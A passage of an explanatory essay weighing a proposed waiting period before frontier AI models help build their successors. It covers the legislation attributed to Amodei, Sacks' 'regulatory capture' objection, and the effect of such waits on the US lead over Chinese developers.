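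The calculation leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security might stop someone from stealing the model, and better alignment might make it less dangerous. Neither benefit requires anyone else to delay their work. But the delay could do harm if it lets a less careful rival take the lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though share prices move for many reasons.

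The legislation Amodei proposes would place a greater burden on developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, employee-level access for evaluators, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may be used to help build the next one. Anthropic has set its own wait at only 14 days. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, although he opposes a general pause. An observed advance in capability would trigger the waiting period, so a government could adopt the rule without agreeing on a value for p(doom). To choose between 14 days and 90, it would need a rough estimate of how much more danger evaluators would find in the extra time.

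David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies were seeking rules to protect them from competitors. This objection doesn't depend on p(doom) either, since companies can exploit a danger whether or not it is real. It seems to apply best to compulsory audits and assessments, which large companies can more easily afford. It applies less clearly to the waiting period, which would restrict the companies with the strongest models first.

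If the risk is small, the main downside of the wait is slower progress and perhaps a smaller lead over China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of models by 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, that lead would disappear after two to four generations. The real delay would probably be shorter, because people could keep working on the next model without the new one's help. But as AI takes over more of the research, which is also why the wait might be needed, going without that help would delay progress more.
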